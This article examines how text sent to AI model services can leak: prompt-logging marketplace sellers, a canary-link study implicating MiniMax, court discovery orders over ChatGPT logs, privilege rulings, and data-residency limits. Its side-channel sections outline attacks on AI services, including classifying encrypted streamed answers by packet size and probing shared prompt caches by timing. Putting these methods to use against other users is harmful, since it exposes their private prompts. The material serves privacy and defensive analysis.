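Inference marketplaces can leak prompts without a break-in. Anyone with access to a model can offer to answer other people's requests, and the lowest-priced offer gets them. Dragos found sellers who listed models cheaply, switched on request logging and read what came in. They appeared to be private individuals on home internet connections. One seller, using a Mac in France, manually tried passwords from two prompts on the researchers' servers, then tested several AWS keys from the same machine.

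The team had sent at least one of those keys to a router, not to the marketplace. The router was forwarding some of its traffic there without telling customers. Its operator has since told Dragos that it stopped doing this. Another seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. Cornelißen adds that, according to Dragos, some of the cheap capacity on these marketplaces runs on stolen keys.

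Encryption in transit does not prevent this exposure, because every company along the route decrypts the prompt before passing it on. McDaniel (2026) points out in *Dragos Canary Study* that a privacy setting binds only the first company. A clinic could sign a strict contract with a router and still have no contract with a man in France who receives its prompts because he offered the lowest price at the time.

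### The links that MiniMax opened

In the most disputed finding, a Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds among requests marked ZDR or "no data collection", so the flags apparently gave no protection. Dragos did not name the laboratory in its report, but Moore later told Reuters that it was MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026).

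OpenRouter, a model router, emailed its paying customers about MiniMax from 21 November. 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, reports that somebody opened links in the test prompts 40 to 130 hours after the requests finished. A filter that checked links as prompts arrived would have opened them at once, so the delay suggests that somebody had stored at least the links. With one exception, the same test on other models from the same providers produced no visits, which points to MiniMax rather than the companies in between. Nobody used the AWS keys that were also planted in the prompts.

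MiniMax first explained, through StreamLake, a company that forwards requests to it, that it had kept content moderation on until 22 October and then turned on zero data retention (ZDR). Dragos saw the link-opening stop on the same date. If this account is right, customers who chose ZDR before then were relying on an inaccurate label.

In a fuller notice on 24 November, MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, saved them in security logs and automatically opened some to check for threats. MiniMax deleted the saved links and disabled the mechanism on the forwarding routes it had confirmed. It found no sign that third parties had obtained prompts or responses, apart from the visits to the links.

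Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt containing a secret link, somebody posted the link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktops and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos's complaint to the provider had included only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have got the rest from a stored copy. That copy could have been a security log entry containing only the link, which an employee investigating the complaint found by searching for those eight characters and then shared with colleagues. Press accounts, however, treat the episode as proof that somebody kept the full prompt.

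The other episode looks worse for MiniMax. After the link-opening stopped, a program on a different cloud tried to download private code repositories whose addresses appeared in the prompts, and did so only for MiniMax's models. A security scanner might open a link to check whether it is dangerous, but copying a customer's code is much harder to explain as a security check. The News International reports that MiniMax did not comment on the Feishu chat or the download attempts.

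### Whether direct connections leaked

For a clinic choosing a supplier, it matters whether these leaks came from AI services in general or from the long chains behind routers. The three breached companies were hosting providers, which typically run models others developed. None of the reported thefts involved a prompt sent directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because the published figures don't include a leak rate for each kind of route, and a careful thief would not have triggered the canaries.

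Sending prompts directly to MiniMax, the model's developer, gave no protection, since the links received the same visits as when requests went through StreamLake, Novita or Atlas Cloud. According to iMagazine's *Badacz wysłał 2 miliony pułapek w promptach AI* (2026), customers who had deliberately chosen an American host were still sending their prompts to China.

Large American companies also returned to links from prompts. One kept visiting a secret link for more than two months after a single request to its search service. A private link to a patient's test results could therefore end up on a crawler's list of pages to visit. The repeat visits don't necessarily mean that a person read the prompt, because search engines routinely revisit pages to keep their indexes current.

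A developer may also pass its users' text to a competitor. In September, Anthropic alleged that two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, had been routing sensitive user data to Anthropic's Claude models. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that China's internet regulator is investigating. If the allegation is true, an American model processed the text of some people who thought they were using a Chinese one.

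Moore advises running models on one's own servers for full control or, failing that, contracting directly with a leading provider and avoiding routers' default pools. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), Dragos says a direct contract carries the smallest exposure available in a hosted service, though a breach at the provider or a data-sharing agreement could still leak the data. It also says that self-hosting makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work. The cheapest complete machine on its list costs $6,950, nearly 13 years of the clinic's estimated $550 annual bill. Patient letters may well be sensitive enough to qualify, but the clinic could remove most of the exposure that Dragos found without buying anything, by avoiding routers and marketplaces.

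### What OpenRouter changed

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), published on 22 November, announced that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints. The researchers had flagged the providers behind some of these endpoints, and OpenRouter removed others as a precaution. It said it had notified all potentially affected customers and that the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It had not named the three providers by 1 December, and neither it nor Dragos has said whether they are the three that attackers broke into.

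OpenRouter is now adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously. It is also checking network paths for undisclosed forwarding and will require validation before restoring ZDR status to any endpoint. These changes are sensible, but they suggest the earlier labels relied largely on providers' own claims. OpenRouter's statement that it was not breached may also sound broader to customers than it is, because they chose OpenRouter and learned from its labels which endpoints stored nothing.

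By default, OpenRouter can send requests to providers that may store data, but a programmer can exclude those providers or allow only zero-data-retention (ZDR) endpoints. Opting out of training in the account settings is weaker, because it excludes providers that train on prompts but not those that only store them. All these settings depend on accurate labels, so Dragos recommends choosing providers by name and checking that changing a setting changes the route.

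Atlas Cloud went further than most. It stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and told customers who had used three of MiniMax's models to treat any secret in their prompts as exposed and to replace it. Such advice helps with a leaked password, which a company can cancel in a minute. It would come too late to help the clinic, because patients can't replace a leaked diagnosis.

### Open databases and share buttons

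Many exposures involve no skilled attacker. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that an internal DeepSeek logging database was open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in readable form and secret keys, and anyone who found it could have run commands on it. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch. Companies were exposing databases in this way long before they had chatbots.

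Users published other conversations themselves, often without realising it. ChatGPT lets people share a conversation through a web link, and in 2025 it offered a checkbox that allowed search engines to list the shared page. That July, the magazine Fast Company found about 4,500 such conversations through Google, some with details of people's health and relationships. OpenAI removed the option within days and worked with search engines to take the pages down. In August, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI. When users pressed Grok's share button, xAI created a public page without asking them whether search engines could list it.

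ChatGPT users had at least ticked a box, though many evidently misread it, while Grok users were not shown one. Neither case involved a break-in, and a contract about training or abuse monitoring would not have covered a page that the user had asked the service to publish. An organisation can prevent such exposure by disabling public sharing for its staff, where the product allows it.

Hosted services' stores of user data are also growing. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes an October 2026 leak at the AI platform 302.ai that exposed 17.6 million files, including business documents and private chats. Uploaded documents can reveal far more than a typed question.

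People also leave their own model servers exposed, just as a hosted service can leave a database open. The main difference is scale. A mistake at a large provider can expose millions of people's conversations at once, while a mistake at the clinic in Lyon would expose only that clinic's patients.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

Even if a provider stores nothing and nobody breaks in, someone watching the network may learn what a conversation is about. Encryption hides the words in a message but not its approximate length or when it was sent. Most assistants stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. An observer therefore sees packets whose sizes and timing depend on the text, so a long drug name makes a larger packet than "yes".

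In November 2025, Microsoft researchers published an attack of this kind called Whisper Leak. They collected encrypted traffic from 100 phrasings of a question about the legality of money laundering and from more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to tell the two apart using only packet sizes and the time between packets. The attack worked well at identifying the chosen topic for most of the 28 models tested, but it did not recover the words of any conversation.

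A classifier can have a high accuracy score and still be poor at spotting a rare topic. Suppose an internet provider watches 10,000 conversations and only one concerns money laundering. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 100 false alarms, so the provider would learn little. At the same one-in-10,000 ratio, Microsoft's researchers found that for many models, a strict enough setting produced no false alarms and still caught 5 to 20% of the target conversations, which might be enough for a government searching for people who ask about a banned subject.

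OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had added protections by the time the research appeared. OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, attach meaningless text of random length to each piece of a streamed answer, which makes the words harder to infer from its size. The researchers also tested sending tokens in larger groups and inserting dummy packets. Each measure weakened the attack, but none stopped it completely.

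A simpler remedy is for the clinic to turn off streaming, so that the whole summary arrives at once. An observer would then learn little more than its total length and how long it took. The secretary would wait a few seconds longer for the first word. The risk was already modest, since an observer who sees traffic from a medical clinic knows that the subject is medicine and would still have to work out which patient a letter concerned. This leak does depend on where the model runs, because a model on the secretary's laptop sends nothing over the network.

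### What a shared cache gives away

A cache can leak information through response times, because an answer starts sooner when the server has already processed the opening of the prompt. If customers share a cache, one can test a guess about what another has sent by submitting a prompt with the guessed opening and measuring the time to the first token. An unusually quick reply suggests that somebody recently sent the same text.

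In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Chenchen Gu and colleagues at Stanford University checked 17 commercial APIs for prompt caching. They sent the same prompts repeatedly, from the same account and from different ones, and tested statistically whether later replies were faster than chance would explain. Seven providers, including OpenAI, were sharing cached text among all their users. The team told the companies before publishing, and at least five made changes, such as restricting each cache to one organisation.

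Using the flaw against the clinic would have been difficult. The match has to start at the first word of the prompt, so an attacker would need the clinic's standing instructions before guessing a patient's name. Cached text also usually expires within minutes or hours. Attackers do better against short or predictable prompts, which take few guesses.

Giving each customer a separate cache prevents this leak between organisations, but not between colleagues who share an account. A server in the clinic's basement has the same weakness if all staff share one cache. A receptionist could in principle test whether a doctor had just asked about a neighbour. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, lets an operator prevent this by adding a secret value to each user's requests, so that only requests with the same value share cached text.

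## Court orders and legal privilege

Hosted providers also hand over customers' text when a court orders them to. In American lawsuits, this usually happens during discovery, the stage before trial when each side must give the other the relevant material it holds. The demand goes to whoever holds a record, even if someone else wrote it, so a dispute between two companies can lead to demands for conversations typed by people who have never heard of it. A judge may order the holder to keep records it would otherwise delete, give them to the other side, or make them public.

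The cases that make the news usually concern one person's chats. *Your AI chats could be used in court* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that The Washington Post found chat histories in 12 legal cases. A copyright lawsuit against OpenAI has affected far more people, almost none of whom are involved in the case.

### The order to stop deleting

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023. The Times and other news publishers claim, among other things, that people use ChatGPT to read their articles without paying. To prove this, they wanted the logs of ChatGPT's answers, but OpenAI was purging conversations within 30 days if users deleted them or chose "Temporary Chat".

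Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, recounts that in January 2025 she refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. She asked instead whether it could set aside the chats users wanted deleted, or anonymise them, but OpenAI gave no clear answer. On 13 May she ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

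Three days later Wang declined to reconsider. She worried that the surviving chats would understate the copying, because people who had used ChatGPT to get round the Times's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and ask OpenAI to delete their chats more often than other users did. She added that she had made the order partly because OpenAI had not answered the question she asked in January.

In an objection on 3 June, OpenAI (2025) replied that the publishers had no evidence that any such person existed, that it still held tens of billions of chats they could sample, and that compliance would take months of engineering. District Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, rejected the objection on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were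 infringing copyright. The inference is plausible, but nobody had shown that the difference was large, and the order overrode the choices of everyone who deleted a chat for any other reason.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or API customers using ZDR endpoints. Enterprise customers were exempt because the judge clarified on 27 May that she had not meant to include them, and another judge might decide otherwise. ZDR customers were exempt because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve, which is more reliable protection than a judge's clarification.

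If the clinic in Lyon had been an ordinary API customer at the time, the order would have covered its letters. OpenAI would also have had to keep the 30-day log as it stood on 13 May, which probably explains why it describes the preserved data as starting in April. Mid-April to late September is 166 days, so OpenAI would have held about 66,400 of the clinic's letters (166 days at 400 a day) instead of the usual 12,000. The clinic would not have caused this, and no term in its contract could have prevented it.

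OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025 under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, so it could then have deleted the clinic's letters. It also agreed to keep saving chats from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains the publishers had named, wherever the users were. OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can access the preserved data.

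### Twenty million conversations

Preserved chats stay with the provider, but the publishers separately sought production, which would give their lawyers and experts access to the chats. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the publishers asked for a sample of 120 million chats in July 2025 and that OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed. OpenAI later tried to hand over only the conversations that touched on the plaintiffs' works, but Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million.

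The 20 million chats were randomly selected from December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that they came only from consumer accounts, not from Enterprise, Edu, Business or API customers. In a brief that November, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers themselves conceded that at most 0.006% of the chats, or 1,200, might help them. The rest still have some use to the plaintiffs, because measuring how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles requires counting the chats in which it doesn't, but that is a lot of private conversation to hand over just to calculate a rate.

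Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He found that Wang had protected users by cutting the sample to 20 million and relying on OpenAI's removal of identifying details and the case's existing protective order. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) notes that he also gave weight to users having "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. Removing names would not hide a patient with a rare illness, and a person who pasted in a specialist's letter would have had to trust OpenAI's software to detect the other identifying details in it.

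The people who wrote the chats had little say. In May 2025, Jason Bramble, president of Spark Innovations, asked to join the case to oppose the preservation order, according to Law360's *OpenAI*. Nearly everyone else depended on OpenAI to argue for them. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* objects that users had no stake in the case and no opportunity to defend their information.

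On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more anonymous chats from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these chats as recently discovered.

In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for misconduct in discovery. They allege that OpenAI told the court searching would be too burdensome when it had already built a searchable set of about 78 million anonymous chats, and that it deleted billions of outputs after the lawsuit began. They also say that the sample it delivered in December 2025 had so many redactions that the court found it unusable (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*). OpenAI says it limited what it shared to protect users' privacy. If the publishers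 are right about the redactions, a court may not accept anonymisation thorough enough to reassure a hospital. In early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

A California judge went further in another case. Victims of the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, their families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI. The judge ordered that the public be allowed to see the killer's conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had tried to keep secret, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Few other users' chats would attract that much public interest, but the court could order the release without the consent of the user or the provider.

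### What the privilege rulings turned on

Some relevant documents are protected from discovery. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit. A client who shows a privileged letter to an outsider normally loses the privilege, but work product usually stays protected unless it reaches the opponent or is likely to. An AI company is an outsider but rarely the opponent, so a chat can fall outside attorney-client privilege and still be protected as work product.

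In February 2026, District Judge Jed Rakoff held in *United States v. Heppner* (2026) that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine protected documents recording a defendant's exchanges with Claude. US prosecutors had charged the defendant, Bradley Heppner, with defrauding investors. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, he used the public version of Claude to work on his situation and later gave the results to his lawyers. The FBI found about 31 documents recording these exchanges when it searched his home, according to HSF Kramer's *New York Court Finds That Client Chats With Claude Are Not Privileged* (2026).

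Attorney-client privilege did not cover Heppner's chats with Claude because Claude is not a lawyer. The chats were also not confidential, because Anthropic's consumer terms allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to third parties. His work-product claim failed because his lawyers conceded that they had not asked him to create the documents. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* points out that the claim would also have failed if he had written them by hand. Giving the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not protect them.

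In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a civil case in Michigan, the plaintiff, Sohyon Warner, was representing herself, with no lawyer directing her work, and had prepared court papers with ChatGPT. The companies she was suing demanded her prompts, the outputs and her activity logs. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti rejected the demand. He wrote that AI programs "are tools, not persons", so using one does not disclose anything to an adversary. He added that a contrary rule "would nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment" (quoted in Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*).

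Most of these grounds have nothing to do with where the model ran.

| Ground | Case | Does it depend on a vendor? | With a local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's terms let it train on and disclose the chats | Heppner | Yes | Falls away |
| The assistant is not a lawyer | Heppner | No | Unchanged |
| No lawyer asked for the work | Heppner | No | Unchanged |
| Giving the chats to a lawyer later does not protect them | Heppner | No | Unchanged |
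| The litigant prepared the material for her own case | Warner | No | Unchanged |
| Using a tool is not disclosure to an opponent | Warner | Yes | Easier to show, since no company receives the text |

Heppner would very probably have lost even if he had used a local model. Privilege applies only when all its elements are met, and running a model on his own laptop would have met only the confidentiality element.

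The vendor matters more when a lawyer is already involved. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and warn that by its reasoning a defendant who used an AI translator to talk to a lawyer would lose the privilege. That defendant is already talking to a lawyer to get legal advice, so the only obstacle to privilege is the company that runs the translator. Translating on the defendant's own machine would remove that obstacle. Rakoff left some room for privilege, writing that if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have worked like a professional acting as the lawyer's agent. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* reads this remark as an invitation to other litigants.

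Later rulings have mostly agreed with the one in Warner. The federal court in Colorado also held that civil litigants do not give up work-product protection merely by using a public AI tool, according to Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026). In June, גיל (2026) reported in *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?* that a Texas court had protected a party's consultation with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute. Akin Gump describes a split between these courts and Rakoff's, but it is narrower than it looks, because Rakoff held that Heppner's documents had never qualified for work-product protection. JD Supra's *Still in the Blast Zone* notes that he did not hold that Heppner had given up that protection by using Claude.

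These are all trial-court decisions, which other judges don't have to follow. After the first two, National Law Review wrote that the most important case was still undecided, in which a client who has a lawyer uses a business version of an assistant. Business terms that rule out training would considerably weaken the argument against privilege that relies on the vendor's access, perhaps enough that a local model would add little protection.

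### Records on one's own disk

The FBI got Heppner's chats without Anthropic's help because they were on his own devices, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* describes. A local model's chat history would have been there too. An opponent in a civil case can also demand local records from their owner.

The owner gains notice of a demand and a chance to object to it. Warner's opponents, for example, had to ask her for what they wanted, so she could object, and she won. The ChatGPT users in the Times case had no comparable chance. The advantage is smaller with a search warrant, because the owner usually learns of it when the officers arrive and can contest it only afterwards.

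A local record is also exposed to fewer lawsuits. Letters kept on the clinic's own server may come up in a dispute that involves the clinic or its patients. If a provider keeps them, they may also come up in any dispute that involves the provider, including one about newspaper articles. Avoiding that additional exposure is probably the largest legal benefit of running the model locally.

This benefits the clinic more than the patients. A demand for letters on the clinic's server would go to the clinic's managers, and patients might know as little about it as ChatGPT users knew about the Times case. The clinic would have good reason to resist the demand, but it might still lose, as OpenAI did despite having its own reasons.

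Nobody can produce a record that was never made. ZDR customers had this protection in 2025 without owning any hardware, while a local model that saves its history by default does not provide it. To get it from a local model, the clinic would have to switch off the chat history and check that the application, the server and the backups were not keeping copies. Even then, the original letters would stay in the patients' files. The clinic would lose the record of what the staff asked and what the model answered, which a patient harmed by a bad summary might need.

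### When deletion becomes unlawful

In US federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be months before anyone files one. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the consequences when a party fails to take reasonable steps and electronic evidence is lost for good. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to repair the harm. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge may tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable, or decide the case against that party. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is also a crime, even if the investigation has not begun, and carries a maximum sentence of 20 years.

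French civil courts have no general discovery stage, so this example uses an American clinic. The clinic runs its model locally and deletes chats after 30 days. One of the model's summaries leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, and 20 days later the patient's lawyer sends a letter. The clinic now has to suspend deletion for that patient's chats, and for backups and logs that contain them. If it lets the software erase the chat ten days later, it may have broken its duty to preserve evidence, even though the deletion was automatic.

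A clinic need not preserve everything. The official notes to Rule 37, which OpenAI cited in its objection, make proportionality a factor in judging whether preservation efforts are reasonable. A clinic that promptly offers to save one patient's records, and explains how, is in a better position than one that says only that saving everything would be too hard. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) likewise describes an opportunity for companies to propose proportionate terms that protect privacy.

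Under the rule, courts punish the loss of records that should have been kept, but they do not generally require anyone to create new ones. If a lawyer asks a clinic for its chats, the clinic has a good explanation for not having them if it turned off chat history two years earlier to protect its patients. It will have to explain the timing to a judge if it did so the day after the lawyer's letter arrived.

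## Data residency and the reach of foreign law

OpenAI had to obey the orders in the New York Times case because American courts have power over an American company. A European customer might hope to escape that power by keeping its data in Europe. Large providers sell this as data residency, a commitment to store or process data in a particular country or region. Customers often assume the commitment covers more than it does. A provider can store every copy of a prompt in Germany, for example, and still send the text to America to generate an answer.

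### Four questions about one prompt

If a US firm stores one of the Lyon clinic's letters in Frankfurt but runs the model that summarises it in Ohio, whether the letter "stays in Europe" depends on whether the clinic is asking about storage or processing.

- Where do the stored copies sit? In Frankfurt, where German police with the right papers could seize the disk.
- Where does inference run? In Ohio. The text crosses the Atlantic each time, even if nothing remains there afterwards.
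- From where can staff reach the text? A data centre's address does not settle this, since an engineer in Seattle or Hyderabad may have permission to open a log in Frankfurt.
- Which state can compel the company? Germany can, because the disk is there, and so can the United States, because the firm is American.

Storing the copy in Frankfurt gives German authorities a way to access the letter without removing the one American authorities already have. Each row in this table includes the changes from the rows above it, until the clinic replaces the provider.

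| Change | Storage | Inference | Staff access | Who can compel the holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Germany | United States | Wherever the firm's staff work | Germany and the US |
| Run inference in Frankfurt | Germany | Germany | Wherever the firm's staff work | Germany and the US |
| Admit only staff based in the EU | Germany | Germany | EU | Germany and the US |
| Switch to a German firm with no American business | Germany | Germany | EU | Germany |
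| Run the model in the clinic's basement | France | France | The clinic | France |

Residency products cover storage, often inference and occasionally staff access. To change the last column, the clinic has to change the company.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and the cloud platforms offer

OpenAI lets API customers choose among ten storage regions, but it runs inference in the chosen region for only three of them: the United States, Europe and, for a few models, the United Arab Emirates. If a hospital picks Canada, OpenAI stores its data there but may process its text, and store it temporarily, elsewhere. Every region outside the United States also requires approval for special retention terms, usually zero data retention (ZDR) or Modified Abuse Monitoring. Under ZDR the main text endpoints store almost nothing, so the promise of Canadian storage would cover very little of the hospital's data,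 and the hospital would have no promise that its text is processed in Canada.

The European option is worth more because it also covers inference. It costs 10% extra on newer models, or about $55 a year on the clinic's estimated bill. OpenAI uses the American network company Cloudflare to receive requests, and Cloudflare decrypts them within the region. Besides ZDR and Modified Abuse Monitoring, OpenAI accepts two settings for Europe that let it retain some text for safety checks. The European option doesn't cover "system data", such as users' profiles and usage statistics, or anything that the assistant sends to another company's tool. The programmer also has to send requests to the European address. If the key comes from a project with no fixed region, OpenAI may process a request sent to the ordinary address anywhere.

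OpenAI offers regional inference for ChatGPT itself in the same three places, but only to eligible Enterprise and Edu customers. Hospital staff's personal accounts don't qualify.

Anthropic offers fewer choices of location to customers who buy from it directly. Anthropic's *Data residency* lists two options for inference, "us" and "global", and only the United States for storage. The clinic therefore couldn't pay Anthropic to keep its letters in Europe. US-only inference costs 10% more than global on recent models. Each reply includes the location where inference ran, which would help a customer catch a wrong setting, but the customer has to trust Anthropic's report. Businesses on the Claude Enterprise plan can also ask for US-only inference, but Anthropic warns that the setting does not affect where it stores their data or where connected services such as Slack process it.

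Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* advertises "regional data residency and inference". European customers get these by using Claude through a cloud platform, as *EU-Region für Claude* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains for Amazon's cloud, AWS. According to Cornelißen, German businesses usually cite data protection law when they ask for a European region, but the tax code is a better reason because it restricts where they may keep their books.

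AWS's *Regional availability by models* compares three routing modes for Amazon Bedrock. A request can stay in one region, be routed among regions in the same geography, such as Europe, or go anywhere in the world. The developer chooses by adding a short prefix to the model's name. For some models the worldwide option is the cheapest, so a developer trying to cut costs could send a hospital's prompts off the continent by changing that prefix. According to AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference*, companies that block the regions they don't use must permit every region on the destination list to use geographic routing, so a customer that had confined itself to Paris would have to let its prompts run elsewhere in Europe. Google Cloud also sells regional endpoints and a global one, and advises customers who need control over location to avoid the global one.

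### Microsoft's boundary and its moving exceptions

Microsoft makes the broadest promise of this kind. Its EU Data Boundary is a contractual commitment to store and process customers' data within the EU and EFTA (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). It covers Microsoft 365, including the assistant Copilot. Microsoft has also announced that Copilot will process prompts domestically for customers in 15 countries.

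The boundary acquired two large exceptions in 2026. The first is flex routing, a setting under which Microsoft may run Copilot inference for European customers in the United States, Canada or Australia when demand peaks. Stored data remains in Europe, apart from limited pseudonymised data (records with the direct identifiers replaced by codes). Flex routing is on by default for customer accounts created after 25 March 2026. Older accounts received notices. According to one reproduced in itelio's *Enabling Flex Routing in the EU and EFTA*, Microsoft had already enabled the setting and would start routing on 17 April. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Compliance Nightmare?* (2026) shows administrators how to turn it off, which takes a minute. But a hospital that bought Copilot in 2025 because of the boundary, and missed the notice, could have had prompts processed in the United States by the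 summer.

The other exception covers models that Microsoft does not run itself. In January 2026 Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor, meaning that it handles customers' data under Microsoft's contracts. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, warned that prompts sent to Claude left Microsoft's cloud for Anthropic's data centres, mainly in the United States. Microsoft therefore listed Claude as outside the boundary and left its main Claude setting off by default in the EU, EFTA and the UK.

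*Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (Lamanna, 2026) announced on 5 November that Microsoft would start processing Claude prompts inside the boundary by the end of the year. It described the setting as disabled by default. Nine days later, *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (Topedia Blog, 2026) reported that Microsoft would switch Claude on for EU and EFTA customers on 9 December unless an administrator had explicitly refused. British customers get the same default on the same day, but Anthropic will process their data in the United States, according to *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (Constantin, 2026). If a hospital in Dublin and one in Belfast both left the default in place, only the Belfast hospital's prompts would be due to go to the United States.

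Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stay off everywhere until an administrator enables them. Once they are enabled, Anthropic stores the data itself, and Microsoft's customer agreement no longer covers it.

Microsoft says engineers access data through virtual desktops hosted inside the boundary and are banned from making bulk transfers out of it. This makes it much harder to carry data away, but it doesn't stop an engineer in another country from reading what is on the screen.

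All these promises depend on settings that the vendor can add, rename or reverse, so the customer has to keep reading the vendor's notices, which a clinic with no IT department will probably not do.

### What European law asks of a transfer

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets personal data leave the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) on certain conditions, set out in its Chapter V. The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country protects data to an "essentially equivalent" standard, as Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* explains. Without one, companies usually rely on standard contractual clauses, Commission-approved terms in which the recipient promises European-level protection. A contract can't bind a foreign government, so the parties must also check whether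 local law would let the recipient keep its promise.

Sending a letter to a server in Ohio for inference is a transfer even if nobody stores it there. Letting a separate company outside the European Economic Area read data remotely is also a transfer under European Data Protection Board guidelines. Hiring a processor in Frankfurt with an American parent company is not in itself a transfer, as long as the data stays in Europe and nobody abroad can open it. A transfer does occur if the processor hands the data over to comply with a foreign order.

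The legal basis for transferring personal data from the EU to the United States has been unstable. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, struck down the Safe Harbor arrangement in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020, both times because of American surveillance (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025). The European Commission adopted a third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, in 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it, arguing among other things that American agencies could still collect data in bulk. The court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025.

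That ruling offers limited reassurance. The General Court judged the framework by the facts of 2023, before President Trump removed three members of the American board that oversees surveillance and privacy. Some of the framework's safeguards rest on an executive order that a president can revoke. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, called the framework politically fragile and exposed to shifts in Washington. Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. The appeal goes to the Court of Justice, which annulled both earlier deals (Euronews, 2025).

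Regional inference reduces a clinic's dependence on the framework. If the framework no longer applied, a clinic that kept its letters in Frankfurt could carry on, while one that sent them to Ohio would have to fall back on contractual clauses and a difficult assessment of American surveillance law.

### What an American order can reach

The CLOUD Act grew out of a dispute over data stored abroad. In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over and won on appeal because the court held that the law did not cover data stored outside the United States. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under American jurisdiction to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored.

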